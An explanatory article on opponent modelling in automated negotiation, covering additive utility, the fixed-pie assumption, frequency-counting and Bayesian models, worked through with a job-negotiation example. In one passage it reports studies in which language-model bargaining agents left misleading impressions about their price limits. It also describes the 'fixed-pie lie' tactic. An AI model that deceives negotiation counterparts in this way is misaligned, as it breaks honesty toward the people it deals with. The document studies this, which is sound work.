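# Opponent modelling in automated negotiation: how agents infer what the other side wants

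## What a negotiator needs to know about the other side

Automated negotiation is bargaining in which a computer program acts for at least one of the parties. Researchers have worked on such programs since the early 1980s, often with online trade in mind, and language models now do some of the bargaining too. The program, or agent, normally knows what its own side wants. It knows much less about its counterpart, the other party to the negotiation, yet it has to make proposals that the counterpart will accept. In opponent modelling, the agent uses the counterpart's offers, words and sometimes emotional expressions to estimate the counterpart's preferences, limits, strategy or feelings. This estimate is called an opponent model. Despite the word "opponent", the practice need not be hostile. In *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation*, Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues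 (2015) survey two decades of this work and note that some agents use their models to maximise the two sides' combined gain.

### Offers under a deadline

Agents commonly bargain by alternating offers. *An Autonomous Negotiating Agent Framework with Reinforcement Learning Based Strategies* (2021) describes a version in which an agent can use its turn to make an offer, accept the last one or walk away. The talks end when one side accepts or leaves, or when the deadline passes. The deadline may be a number of rounds or an amount of clock time. Baarslag and colleagues point out that without time pressure, neither side would have a reason to accept, and an agent could keep making proposals until it had learned what the other side likes.

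A deadline also determines which agent makes the final proposal, which can be a large advantage. *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines* (2011) works through a simple case in which two agents divide a pie that shrinks to a fraction δ of its size after a round without agreement. If there is only one round, the agent that proposes can keep everything, because its counterpart gets nothing by refusing. If there are two rounds, the other agent makes the final proposal and could keep the whole remaining pie, δ. The opening agent therefore has to offer δ in the first round and keeps 1 − δ. If δ is 0.9, the second round cuts the opening agent's share from the whole pie to a tenth of it. This reasoning requires each agent to know the deadline, but in practice a counterpart's deadline is often private and the agent has to guess it.

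### A job negotiation in numbers

Suppose that an employer's agent and an employee's agent have to agree on three issues, an issue being one point that the parties must settle. Each issue has three options, the possible settlements. The employer would like a low salary, one remote day a week and an early start. The employee would like the opposite on every issue. They also differ in how much they care about each one:

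| Issue | Options | Employer's weight | Employee's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | low, medium, high | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Remote days | 1, 2, 3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Start date | early, middle, late | 0.3 | 0.1 |

An issue weight is the share of a party's total utility that depends on one issue, and each party's weights sum to 1. Each side values its best option on an issue at 1, the middle option at 0.5 and its worst at 0. The usual way to turn this into the value of a whole deal is additive utility, which multiplies the weight of each issue by the value of the chosen option and adds up the results:

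utility = (salary weight × salary value) + (remote weight × remote value) + (start weight × start value)

If the two sides settle everything in the middle, at (medium, 2, middle), each gets exactly 0.5. Now take (low, 3, early), where the employer gets its way on salary and start date and the employee gets three remote days:

- employer: 0.6 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.9
- employee: 0.3 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.6

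Both do better than they would by meeting in the middle, the employer by 0.4 and the employee by 0.1. They gain without any extra money because each side gives way on what matters less to it.

The deal (low, 3, early) is also Pareto-efficient, meaning no other deal is better for one party without being worse for the other. Nine of the 27 possible deals are Pareto-efficient, and they divide the benefits very differently.

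| Deal | Employer | Employee | Pareto-efficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (low, 1, early) | 1 | 0 | yes |
| (low, 3, early) | 0.9 | 0.6 | yes |
| (medium, 3, early) | 0.6 | 0.75 | yes |
| (medium, 2, middle) | 0.5 | 0.5 | no |
| (high, 3, early) | 0.3 | 0.9 | yes |
| (high, 3, late) | 0 | 1 | yes |

An outsider with both columns can draw up this table. Neither agent can, since each knows only its own column.

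Additive utility leaves out any dependence between issues, so it cannot describe an employee for whom a third remote day matters more if the salary is too low to live near the office. Researchers accept this limitation because the sum is quick to compute and reduces a counterpart's preferences to a handful of numbers that an agent might be able to estimate.

A concession is a new offer that is worth less to the party making it than its previous offer. Suppose the employer opens with (low, 1, early). If it moves to (low, 2, early), it loses 0.05 and the employee gains 0.3. If it moves to (medium, 1, early) instead, it loses 0.3, six times as much, and the employee gains 0.15, half as much. An employer who doesn't know the employee's weights can calculate its own loss from each move but not the employee's gain.

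Researchers also assume that each party has a target utility, which is the utility it seeks for itself at a given moment. Many agents start with a high target, lower it over time, and at each turn send an offer whose utility is close to it. If the employer's target has fallen to 0.7, the offer (medium, 1, early) meets it exactly and gives the employee 0.15. The offer (low, 3, middle) is better for both, giving the employer 0.75 and the employee 0.65. The standard time-based tactics that Baarslag and colleagues describe have no opponent model and pick the offer nearest the target, so they would choose the first offer, which the employee is much more likely to refuse.

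Finally, each party has a reservation value, the worst deal it would accept rather than walk away, given as a utility or, where only money is at stake, as a price. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) illustrates the price version with a kilogram of rice. The buyer can get the rice elsewhere for $2.00 and the seller can sell it elsewhere for $1.00, so any price in between leaves both better off, and $1.50 splits the gain evenly. In the job negotiation, if the employee holds another offer and rates it at 0.55, they would reject the middle compromise, at 0.5, but (low, 3, early) would still be acceptable.

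### The fixed-pie assumption

When a buyer and seller bargain over the price of rice, every cent the buyer saves is a cent the seller loses. The fixed-pie assumption is the belief that all bargaining works this way, so no exchange across issues can help both sides. Pietroni, Van Kleef and colleagues (2008), in *Emotions as Strategic Information*, stress that the belief is sometimes correct, as when there is a single issue that matters equally to both parties. It is often wrong when there are several issues, because parties tend to weigh them differently.

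An employer that makes this assumption in the job negotiation takes the employee's weights to be the same as its own, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, with the preferred options reversed. The employee's utility for any deal is then 1 minus the employer's. This gives the employee 0.5 for the middle settlement, which happens to be right, but only 0.1 for (low, 3, early), when the true value is 0.6. Because the two sides' utilities appear to add up to 1 in all 27 deals, every deal looks Pareto-efficient and there seem to be no joint gains to find. The employer might still propose (low, 3, early), since remote days matter least to it, but it would regard the offer as a harsh opening demand and expect a refusal.

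Thompson and Hastie (1990), in *Social perception in negotiation*, found in two studies that most negotiators began by mistakenly expecting the other party's interests to be completely opposed to their own. They did most of their learning to the contrary within a few minutes, and those who learned early earned more than those who learned late. *Mythical Fixed Pie* (2017) describes a simulation in which the two parties wanted exactly the same outcome on two of eight issues, yet 39% of pairs failed to agree on that outcome for at least one of the two.

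A lack of information only partly explains why negotiators assume that the other side's preferences mirror their own. In two experiments in *Unfixing the fixed-pie* (2000), negotiators who had to answer for the way they negotiated were more willing to give up this assumption, even when the experimenters kept the exchange of information constant, so the other negotiators had the evidence too. An agent whose model starts from mirrored preferences therefore needs some way of revising them.

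### What an agent can estimate, and from what

Baarslag and colleagues found that the opponent models in their survey all estimate some combination of the counterpart's preferences, rule for accepting offers, deadline and bidding strategy. The acceptance rule includes the reservation value, and preferences consist of issue weights and option values. The researchers left out emotions because automated negotiators did not yet use them, though agents that negotiate with people have reason to use them.

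| What the agent estimates | Evidence in the negotiation |
|---|---|
| Issue weights | Which issues the counterpart gives way on early, and which it holds; statements about what matters |
| Option values | Which options it asks for, and which it moves to when it gives way |
| Reservation value | Concessions that dry up as the deadline nears; refusals; claims about other offers |
| Deadline | Concessions that suddenly grow; remarks about time |
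| Strategy | The size and timing of concessions, and whether they follow the agent's own |
| Feelings | Words and facial expressions in reply to a proposal |

How much an agent needs to know about its counterpart depends on its goal. In a negotiation over price alone, the counterpart's reservation price is enough to determine which offers it could accept. To find Pareto-efficient deals across several issues, the agent needs to know at least how the counterpart ranks the possible deals. Knowing the weight the counterpart gives each issue and the value it gives each option is better still.

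All of this evidence is indirect, and most of it fits more than one explanation. An employee who makes five offers in a row that all include three remote days may value those days highly, or may plan to give them up later in exchange for salary. An employer who stops conceding may have reached its limit, or may have more time to negotiate. To choose between these explanations, an agent has to assume something about how counterparts behave, such as that they concede first on the issues they value least.

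The estimates also depend on one another, so a mistake about the other side's preferences can lead to a mistake about its strategy. Suppose the employee moves from (high, 3, late) to (high, 3, early), a concession of 0.1 by the employee's own weights. An employer who assumes the employee shares its weights will count the move as a concession of 0.3, conclude that the employee is conceding quickly, and perhaps wait for more. Some designs model preferences and strategy separately. *ChargingBoul* (2025) describes an agent from the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, a yearly contest between negotiating programs. The agent has one component for the counterpart's preferences and another for the counterpart's bidding strategy, and it uses the estimated preferences to judge when to concede.

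The amount of evidence varies enormously. Two programs may exchange thousands of offers in under a minute, while two people might exchange ten. People make up for having fewer offers by talking and reacting to proposals. Pietroni and colleagues argue that anger at a proposal on an issue suggests that the issue matters to the angry party. Happiness is harder to interpret because it may mean either that the proposal gives the person what they wanted or that the issue was never important to them.

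A counterpart chooses what it says, so its words can mislead. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) simulated supply-chain bargaining in which each language-model buyer had one of two private types, and a classifier sorted the buyers' messages by what they disclosed. The rate of truthful disclosure was 52.1% for one type and 48.2% for the other, while buyers posed as the wrong type at rates of only 1.4% and 4.0%. Miceli-Barone and colleagues report less favourable results. They had a language model judge how honestly bargaining agents spoke about their own price limits, on a scale from 0 for outright lies to 4 for full helpfulness even against one's own interest. When one agent knew both limits and the other knew only its own, the better-informed agent averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 in all five models tested, where 1 means misleading but technically true. The tasks and measures differ, and no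 human validated the classifier's labels in the supply-chain study. Still, the results are compatible if these agents rarely state a falsehood but often leave a false impression, which would be a problem for any opponent model that takes statements at face value.

### Why parties hide their preferences

The employer and the employee could avoid guessing by telling each other their weights. Negotiators are reluctant to do this because a counterpart who knows what they want can demand more in return for it. Pietroni and colleagues give the example of a car salesman who cares more about the delivery date than the price. Saying so might lead to a better deal for both sides, but he is unlikely to tell a buyer that price is secondary. Even a truthful disclosure may achieve little, because the listener has reason to suspect a ploy.

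Murnighan, Babcock and colleagues (1999), in *The Information Dilemma in Negotiations*, found in two experiments that negotiators were worse off for revealing their preferences. Thompson (1991), in *Information exchange in negotiation*, had found, however, that joint outcomes improved even when only one member of a pair gave information, and that those who gave it did not end up at a disadvantage to their counterparts. The kind of task probably explains part of the difference. Murnighan and colleagues' model implies that information helps both sides when there is much to gain from exchange, but helps the experienced negotiator at the other's expense when the task is mostly a contest. An offer can reveal as much as a statement. Making the first offer is usually an advantage, but *The first-mover disadvantage* (2014) reports that it can backfire when it reveals that both parties want the same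 thing on some issue, because an astute recipient can exploit this.

Better rules would not remove the difficulty. Miceli-Barone and colleagues cite a theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite on bargaining between a buyer and a seller who each know only their own price limit. In general, no rules that both sides would accept and that reward honesty can guarantee that every worthwhile trade takes place.

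*Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) argues that an agent's pattern of behaviour can reveal its budget or reservation value even if the agent never states it. The paper proposes adding carefully measured randomness to the agent's bargaining, which cut the accuracy of an adversary's inferences by 43 to 50% in 3,000 simulated negotiations. The simulations used the paper's own model of bargaining, so the protection may be weaker against counterparts who bargain differently.

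### Two uses of an estimate

Designers build opponent models to avoid long or failed talks, adapt to the counterpart, and reach deals that are good for both sides, according to Baarslag and colleagues. Adapting can be unfriendly. For example, an agent that knows its counterpart has an earlier deadline can stall until the counterpart gives way.

Both uses are possible in the job negotiation. With a fair estimate of the employee's weights, the employer can find (low, 3, early), which benefits both sides. But if the employee's agent learns that the employer would accept anything above 0.25, it can hold out for (high, 3, early), which raises the employee's utility from 0.6 to 0.9 and lowers the employer's from 0.9 to 0.3. Both deals are Pareto-efficient, so an observer can't tell from efficiency alone which use an agent has made of its model.

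In the standard results from game theory, if only one side knows the other's limit, that side gets most of the gain. But when Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested five language models, the uninformed side took the larger share, so an agent with an accurate estimate won't necessarily use it.

The same instructions can recommend both uses. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) gives some of its language-model agents a summary of what the counterpart finds critical, important or unimportant, with advice on using it. One line reads "Their CRITICAL items = YOUR leverage". The next recommends pushing hard for whatever the agent values and the counterpart hardly cares about, because the counterpart loses almost nothing by yielding there. An employer who followed the second line would press for the early start, which the employee can concede at a loss of 0.1. Treating remote days as leverage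 means demanding a large concession from the employee for something the employer can grant at a loss of 0.1.

Knowing the counterpart's priorities also makes it easier to lie well. *The Misrepresentation Game* (Gratch, Nazari and Johnson, 2016) analyses the "fixed-pie lie", in which a negotiator claims to have the same priorities as the counterpart. In the job negotiation, the employer would say that remote days matter most to it, with weights of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, and would then propose (low, 3, early) as if making a sacrifice. The employee would get 0.6 and think the employer gets 0.4, when the employer actually gets 0.9. The lie is easy to believe because it matches what most people already expect of a negotiation.

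Gratch and colleagues tried this on 75 people recruited online, who read a dialogue about dividing a basket of fruit and decided whether to accept the final offer, which was the same for everyone. When the proposer had feigned matching priorities, 88% accepted, compared with 58% when the proposer had described its priorities honestly and 56% when it had disclosed nothing. Participants also rated the offer as fairer after the lie, at 3.73 on a five-point scale against 2.81 after the honest account, and they trusted the liar about as much as the honest proposer. They were only imagining a negotiation and could not make a counter-offer, so the gap in acceptance might well be smaller in a real one.

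## Estimating priorities by counting what is offered

A negotiator can lie about its priorities at little risk, but an offer is harder to fake because the other side may accept it. A negotiating program also often has only offers to learn from. The simplest way to learn from them is with a frequency model, which counts how often options recur and issues stay unchanged in the counterpart's offers. Baarslag and colleagues describe the reasoning: a party more often offers the options it prefers, and an issue that it changes often probably matters little to it.

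Two early entrants in the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, Agent Smith and HardHeaded, used models of this kind. Hendrikx (2012), in *Evaluating the Quality of Opponent Models in Automated Bilateral Negotiations*, describes Agent Smith's model as similar to HardHeaded's but far less efficient to compute. HardHeaded's became the most popular version. Tunalı, Aydoğan and Sanchez-Anguix (2017), in *Rethinking Frequency Opponent Modeling in Automated Negotiation*, set out how it works:

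1. Give all *n* issues the same starting weight, 1/*n*.
2. Compare each new offer with the counterpart's previous one, and increase the weight of every issue whose option has not changed.
3. Rescale the weights so that they sum to 1.
4. For the option values, count how many offers contain each option, and divide by the count of the most frequent option on the same issue.

If a counterpart has asked for a Dell laptop 20 times, a Mac 15 times and an HP 10 times, step 4 gives the three brands values of 1, 0.75 and 0.5.

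### Four offers from the employee

Suppose that the employee in the job negotiation makes these four offers:

| Offer | Employee's true utility | Unchanged since the previous offer |
|---|---|---|
| (high, 3, late) | 1 | |
| (high, 3, middle) | 0.95 | salary, remote days |
| (high, 3, early) | 0.9 | salary, remote days |
| (medium, 3, early) | 0.75 | remote days, start date |

The employer's agent sees the offers but not the utilities. It starts with a weight of 1/3 on each issue, adds 0.1 whenever an issue stays the same, and rescales once at the end:

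- salary: 1/3 + 0.2 = 0.533
- remote days: 1/3 + 0.3 = 0.633
- start date: 1/3 + 0.1 = 0.433

The total is 1.6, and dividing by it gives estimated weights of 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27. The employee's true weights are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, so the estimate ranks the issues correctly but puts their weights too close together. Part of the error comes from the equal starting weights. Without them, the weights would be in the ratio 2 : 3 : 1, or 0.33, 0.50 and 0.17. The rest comes from counting changes without measuring how much they matter to the employee. Remote days gained weight at every comparison and could not have gained more, whether their true weight was 0.5 or 0.9.

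Tunalı and colleagues note that a correct ranking of the issues is normally enough for an agent to make trade-offs, but the agent also needs accurate option values to make its offers appealing.

In this example, the model gets the option values wrong. The early start appears in two offers, and the middle and late starts in one each. The model therefore gives "early" a value of 1 and the other two 0.5, although the employee likes the early start least. The employee moved to the early start as a concession, then kept it in the next offer while conceding on salary, and the model counted the repeated concession as a preference.

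Even so, the employer is better off than it would be with the fixed-pie assumption, under which the employee's estimated utility for (low, 3, early) was 0.1. The frequency model estimates it at 0.67, much closer to the true 0.6. This is partly luck, because 0.27 of the estimate comes from the mistake about the start date. Without that mistake the estimate would be 0.40, still well above the model's 0.25 for settling everything in the middle, so the employer has reason to propose the better deal either way.

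### Other ways to count

Designers have tried several other counts, mostly to get better issue weights. Tunalı and colleagues describe a model that bases an issue's weight on how often its most-offered option appears. N.A.S.H., one of the models that Hendrikx compares, counts how often the counterpart offers what the model assumes to be its best option. If the agent takes the options in the opening offer to be the best ones, and rescales the counts to sum to 1, the employee's four offers give the following weights:

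| Method | Salary | Remote days | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged issues, from equal weights | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Most-offered option | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| Option in the opening offer | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| True weights | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The opening offer gives the best estimate and also identifies "late" as the employee's favourite start date. But this method works only if the counterpart opens with its ideal deal. Many agents do, including seven of the eight opponents that Hendrikx used. The exception, IAMcrazyHaggler, picks its first offer at random, so the method would treat an arbitrary set of options as its favourites for the rest of the talks.

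Agent X uses a more complex variant of HardHeaded's model that also takes repeated offers into account. Baarslag and colleagues mention a model by Hao and Leung that counts options and leaves out issue weights.

### Repetition, fluctuation and trades

HardHeaded's rule assumes that the counterpart steadily lowers its demands, tries out different offers instead of repeating a few, and concedes least on the issues it values most. Tunalı and colleagues point out that many good agents do none of these things consistently.

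Repeated offers distort the estimates most obviously. Suppose the employee sends (medium, 3, early) ten more times. No issue changes from one offer to the next, so every issue gains the same amount, and the estimated weights move from 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27 to 0.33, 0.36 and 0.31. With more repetition they all approach 1/3, and they do so faster if the agent rescales after every offer, since each repeat then divides the gap between a weight and 1/3 by 1.3. The model also makes medium the employee's favourite salary, because medium now appears in eleven offers and high in three. Some agents repeat offers specifically to hide their preferences, and this tactic is effective against the counting rule.

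A subtler problem is that an opponent's offers can fluctuate. AgentK, which won the 2010 competition, sends any offer worth more to it than its current minimum. Its demands fall over time, but one offer may be worth more to it than the last, and an issue may change for no particular reason. Comparing consecutive offers therefore picks up a lot of noise.

The third assumption tends to fail later in the talks. Most agents begin by demanding their best deals, so their demands on the important issues stay the same. Once they lower their target, they can reach it by conceding on an important issue and asking for more on the others. If the employee follows the four offers with (high, 2, early), worth 0.6, it gives up a remote day and asks for the high salary again, leaving only the start date unchanged. The estimated weights become 0.31, 0.37 and 0.31, so the start date ties with salary, even though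 salary matters three times as much to the employee.

### Comparing windows of offers

Tunalı and colleagues try to fix these problems by comparing blocks of offers instead of single ones. Their agent divides the counterpart's offers into consecutive windows of equal length that do not overlap. Whenever a window fills up, the agent updates the weights:

1. For each issue, it compares how often each option appears in the latest two windows. It uses a chi-squared test, a standard check on whether two sets of counts differ by more than chance would explain. If the test finds no significant difference, the agent treats the issue as unchanged.
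2. For each issue that did change, it uses its current option values to estimate whether the counterpart is now asking for less. If so, it records a concession.
3. If it has recorded at least one concession, it adds weight to all the unchanged issues.

A counterpart that repeats the same offer makes no concession, so the weights do not change. Random variation also matters less, because the agent uses the mix of options over many offers.

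To deal with late trades, the agent gives later updates less influence. The amount it adds in step 3 is

Δ(t) = α × (1 − t^β)

where *t* runs from 0 at the start of the talks to 1 at the deadline. The researchers set α to 10 and β to 5. The agent therefore adds almost 10 at the beginning, 9.7 halfway through, 4.1 when a tenth of the time remains and nothing at the deadline. This assumes that early behaviour is the better guide to what a counterpart values.

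One could apply the same idea to the option counts, although Tunalı and colleagues don't. If each of the employee's offers counted half as much as the one before, the late start would score 1, the middle start 0.5 and the early start 0.375, which is the right order. Repeating the last offer forever would raise the early start only to 0.5. But the first two offers would make up about three quarters of the evidence, so a counterpart that opened at random could permanently mislead the agent.

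For the option values, Tunalı and colleagues instead add 1 to every count and raise the result to the power of 0.25 before dividing by the largest. An option's estimated value then grows more slowly as the counterpart repeats it. After the ten extra offers, the high salary gets 0.27 under the original rule and 0.76 under the new one, while the medium salary gets 1 under both. The order is still wrong, but the error is smaller. The new rule also shrinks real differences. The low salary, which the employee has never offered and likes least, gets 0.54.

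The researchers tested both models with the same bidding strategy in 3,200 negotiations across eight scenarios. They scored how well the estimated order of the issues matched the true one, from −1 for the exact reverse to 1 for a perfect match. Against IAmHaggler2011, which often repeats offers, the score rose from 0.32 with HardHeaded's rule to 0.78 with windows. More surprisingly, it rose from 0.35 to 0.70 against a simple agent that concedes only late, which the researchers had included as a case that broke none of the assumptions. Perhaps this agent changes its offers so little for most of the negotiation that it resembles one that repeats them. The score rose in all eight scenarios and against all five opponents, though in one scenario only from 0.32 to 0.35.

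Each window needs many offers for the test to detect a change. If the employer split the employee's four offers into two windows of two, the start date would go from one late and one middle to two early. An ordinary chi-squared test would still give a p-value of about 0.14, well above the usual 0.05 threshold. No issue would count as changed, so the employer would learn nothing about the weights.

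The method can also miss a concession because it uses option counts to detect one. Suppose the employee asks for a late start in ten offers and an early start in the next ten. The two options now have equal counts, and so equal values, so the agent records no concession on the start date. If nothing else changed, the agent would not raise its estimates of how much salary and remote days matter to the employee.

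### Comparing pairs of offers

An agent using a conflict-based model compares pairs of offers instead of keeping a tally. It assumes that its counterpart starts with what it likes best and concedes from there, so an earlier offer is worth more to the counterpart than a later one. Baarslag and colleagues describe an example from Buffett and Spencer, who studied negotiations over which items to include in a set. If the counterpart first asks for items X and Y and later for X and Z, the agent can infer that the counterpart values Y above Z.

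The employee's first three offers differ only in the start date. Comparing them correctly shows that the employee prefers late to middle and middle to early. Counting options gave the wrong order. The third and fourth offers differ only in salary and show that the employee prefers high to medium.

These comparisons give no information about the issue weights, because each later offer is worse for the employee on one issue and no better on any other. The fifth offer, (high, 2, early), which made the frequency model worse, gives this method its first evidence about the weights. Compared with (medium, 3, early), it has a better salary and one fewer remote day. If the employee likes it less, the lost day must matter more than the extra salary, and if the options on each issue are evenly spaced, remote days must have the larger weight.

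It also gives the employer a reason to question the fixed-pie assumption. With mirrored weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, the fourth offer would be worth 0.4 to the employee and the fifth 0.65. An employee who is conceding would not move to an offer worth more to them, so the employer has to give up either the fixed-pie assumption or the assumption that the employee is conceding.

Every offer can be compared with every other, so ten offers yield 45 pairs, although many add nothing new. This makes the approach attractive when offers are scarce, as in talks with people. But the results depend heavily on the order of the offers. If the employee had sent (high, 2, early) before (medium, 3, early), the same reasoning would have put salary above remote days. A counterpart like AgentK, whose offers go up and down in value, will regularly produce such reversed pairs. The comparisons also cover only the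 offers the counterpart has made, and usually leave some of its preferences unknown.

A method that Baarslag and colleagues describe, called candidate elimination, also learns from the offers a counterpart refuses, which counting and comparing its offers ignore. If the employee offers (medium, 3, early) and turns down (medium, 2, early), the agent concludes that the third remote day is important and rules out deals without it. The method assumes only that the counterpart's preferences stay the same during the talks. But a party may refuse an acceptable offer in the hope of a better one, and the agent would then rule out deals that were still possible.

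### When counting works, and signs that it doesn't

Counting works best when there are many offers and each issue has only a few discrete options. If the parties negotiated a salary to the nearest dollar, the same figure might never come up twice, so the designer would have to group salaries into bands before counting.

Counting offers is also fast, which matters when the deadline is in clock time, because an agent that spends longer updating its model exchanges fewer offers. Hendrikx left two Bayesian models, which weigh rival hypotheses about the counterpart, out of the tests because their designers had not built them for negotiations with more than 1,000 possible deals, and one test scenario had 188,160. Frequency models clearly outperformed the remaining Bayesian ones. Hendrikx had earlier co-designed TheNegotiator Reloaded, an entrant in the 2012 competition. The team gave it a Bayesian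 model because a bug in the testing software had made HardHeaded's frequency model look poor, and found out after submitting it that a frequency model would have been better.

Counting is also fast enough to be practical outside the competition. Tunalı and colleagues cite a version that ran in real time during trade talks in the video game *Civilization IV* and shortened the negotiations. Competition agents have continued to use frequency models. In *Deep Learnable Strategy Templates for Multi-Issue Bilateral Negotiation*, Bagga, Paoletti and Stathis (2022) tested their learning agent against several existing ones, including AgreeableAgent2018, which uses a frequency model.

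An agent can't check its estimates against the counterpart's true preferences, but it can look for warning signs. One is that the estimated weights drift towards equality while the counterpart repeats its offers. Another is that the model rates an option as the counterpart's favourite although the counterpart didn't open with it.

The agent can also use the finished model to value the offers it has already received. For the employee's four offers, HardHeaded's rule gives values of 0.86, 0.86, 1 and 0.78. According to these figures, the employee liked its third offer more than its first, so it asked for more before it conceded anything. A counterpart may behave like that, especially if it picks its offers at random. If it otherwise seems to be conceding steadily, a mistake in the counts is more likely.

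## Estimating priorities by Bayesian updating

Counting shows which issues a counterpart concedes on, but not how much value it loses with each concession. An agent can estimate that loss if it assumes something about how fast the counterpart lowers its demands. Hindriks and Tykhonov built a method on this idea in *Opponent Modelling in Automated Multi-Issue Negotiation Using Bayesian Learning* (2008), and several competition agents later adopted it. The agent lists the preferences its counterpart might have, gives each a probability, and revises the probabilities after every offer.

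### From an offer to a probability

Each hypothesis on the list combines a ranking of the issues with a pattern of option values for every issue. The method turns a ranking into weights by a fixed rule. With *n* issues, the least important has rank 1, the most important has rank *n*, and an issue of rank *r* gets the weight 2*r* / (*n*(*n* + 1)). Three issues therefore always have weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The closest match to the employee's true weights of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 is 0.33, 0.50 and 0.17.

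Hindriks and Tykhonov allow three shapes for the option values. The value can rise steadily from the lowest option to the highest, fall steadily, or rise to a peak and then fall. A mixture of several shapes, each with its own probability, can approximate more complicated preferences.

The agent can calculate what an offer would be worth to the counterpart under each hypothesis. To judge which hypothesis explains the offer best, it also needs to know what the counterpart was aiming for. Hindriks and Tykhonov assume that a counterpart opens with its best deal and then concedes. In their experiments the assumed target utility was

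u′(t) = 1 − 0.05t

where *t* is 0 for the first offer, 1 for the second, and so on. The likelihood of an offer is the probability that the counterpart would make it if the hypothesis were true. It falls as the gap grows between the target and *u*, the offer's utility under that hypothesis:

likelihood ∝ exp(−(u − u′)² / 2σ²)

The standard deviation σ expresses how far the agent expects real offers to stray from the assumed path. A small σ makes the agent learn quickly, but Hindriks and Tykhonov warn that too small a value can lead to wrong results.

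The agent then applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each hypothesis's current probability by the likelihood of the new offer under that hypothesis and rescaling the results so that they sum to 1. Without earlier information, all hypotheses start equally probable. To estimate a deal's value to the counterpart, the agent averages the deal's utility over all the hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities.

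### Two hypotheses about the employee

Suppose the employer's agent considers only two hypotheses about the employee's weights for salary, remote days and start date. H1 has the true weights, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. H2 has the employer's own weights, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, as the fixed-pie assumption would suggest. The employee prefers the same options under both hypotheses, and each hypothesis starts with a probability of 0.5. The agent sets σ to 0.1 and assumes the target falls by 0.05 with each offer.

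| Offer | Assumed target | Utility under H1 | Utility under H2 | Probability of H1 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (high, 3, late) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| (high, 3, middle) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| (high, 3, early) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.92 |

The first offer is worth 1 under both hypotheses, so it leaves the odds unchanged. The second fits H1 exactly but misses the target by 0.10 under H2, which multiplies the odds on H2 by exp(−0.5), or 0.61. The third misses by 0.20 under H2 and multiplies the odds by exp(−2), or 0.14. Together the two offers reduce the odds on H2 from 1 to 0.082, so the final probability of H1 is 1/1.082, or 0.92.

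The employer can now see the value of trading remote days for salary and start date. It estimates the employee's utility at 0.56 for (low, 3, early), compared with 0.5 for the middle option on every issue.

Having only two hypotheses makes the task look easier than it is. If the agent considers all six rankings of the issues, using the method's rank-based weights, the same offers lead it to assign a probability of 0.96 to the start date mattering least. It can't yet tell whether salary or remote days matters most, because neither has changed. After the employee's fourth offer, which lowers the salary to medium, the agent assigns the correct ranking a probability of 0.86.

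### Keeping the number of hypotheses down

With *n* issues and *m* possible shapes for each, there are n! × mⁿ hypotheses, all of which the agent would have to update after every offer. The job negotiation has 6 rankings of its three issues and 3 possible shapes for each, which makes 162 hypotheses. Five issues with three shapes each make 29,160, and ten make about 214 billion.

Hindriks and Tykhonov's scalable version learns each part of the model separately. For every issue, it keeps one set of probabilities for the possible weights and another for the possible shapes. With weights of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, for example, ten issues need only 110 weight hypotheses and 30 shape hypotheses. To update one issue, the agent holds all the others at their current average estimates and checks which weight or shape would bring the offer's total utility closest to the target. It uses the estimates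 from before the offer for every update, so the order of the updates doesn't affect the result.

This works only if the other estimates are already reasonably good, and early in the talks they may not be. Suppose the agent knows the option values but gives every issue a weight of 1/3, and it assumes a target of 0.95 when it receives the offer (high, 3, middle). Salary and remote days contribute 0.67 of that, so the start date appears to contribute the other 0.28. Since a middle start has a value of 0.5, the best-fitting weight for the start date is 0.57. The true weight is 0.1, and the employee has just conceded on this issue. The full version avoids this mistake because the weights in each of its hypotheses sum to 1, so an offer worth 0.95 implies a low weight on whatever the employee gave up.

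### Results against one opponent

Hindriks and Tykhonov tested their agents in three negotiations, always against an opponent that used the Trade-Off strategy, which looks for deals that resemble the counterpart's last offer. It relies on public knowledge of how similar the options are and assumes that all issues matter equally. Among deals worth about the same to itself, the Bayesian agent looked for the one it estimated was worth most to the other side. When it could find no further improvement, it lowered its own target by a fixed step.

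In the first negotiation, an employer and an employee bargained over five issues and wanted the same outcome on one of them. Only the Bayesian agents reached a nearly Pareto-efficient deal. Agents using ABMP, an older strategy based only on an agent's own utilities, conceded almost equally on every issue.

In the second negotiation, a dealer and a buyer had opposite preferences on four issues with 30 options each, or 810,000 possible deals. The researchers varied the dealer's strategy:

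| Dealer's strategy | Dealer's utility | Buyer's utility |
|---|---|---|
| ABMP | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Trade-Off | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Bayesian, with or without prior knowledge of the domain | 0.83 | 0.76 |

Most of the advantage over ABMP comes from making some attempt to suit the other side. Learning the weights raised the dealer's result by another 0.05 over Trade-Off and lowered the buyer's by 0.01.

The researchers tested the scalable version on a third negotiation, with ten issues and 7,128,000 possible deals. It performed about as well as Trade-Off during the talks and reached a somewhat better agreement. But without prior knowledge of the domain, it sometimes made offers much worse for both sides than its earlier ones.

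Hindriks and Tykhonov did not compare the estimates with the opponent's true preferences, but left this to later work. The results therefore show that the agent reached good deals against this opponent, but not how accurate its model was.

### Fast concessions or different priorities

In the worked example, the employer's agent reached the right answer because it assumed the right rate of concession. If it had assumed that the employee's target utility falls by 0.15 with each offer, the targets would be 1, 0.85 and 0.70, which are exactly the utilities of the three offers under H2. The utilities under H1 would differ from the targets by 0.10 on the second offer and 0.20 on the third, and the probability of H2 would end at 0.92.

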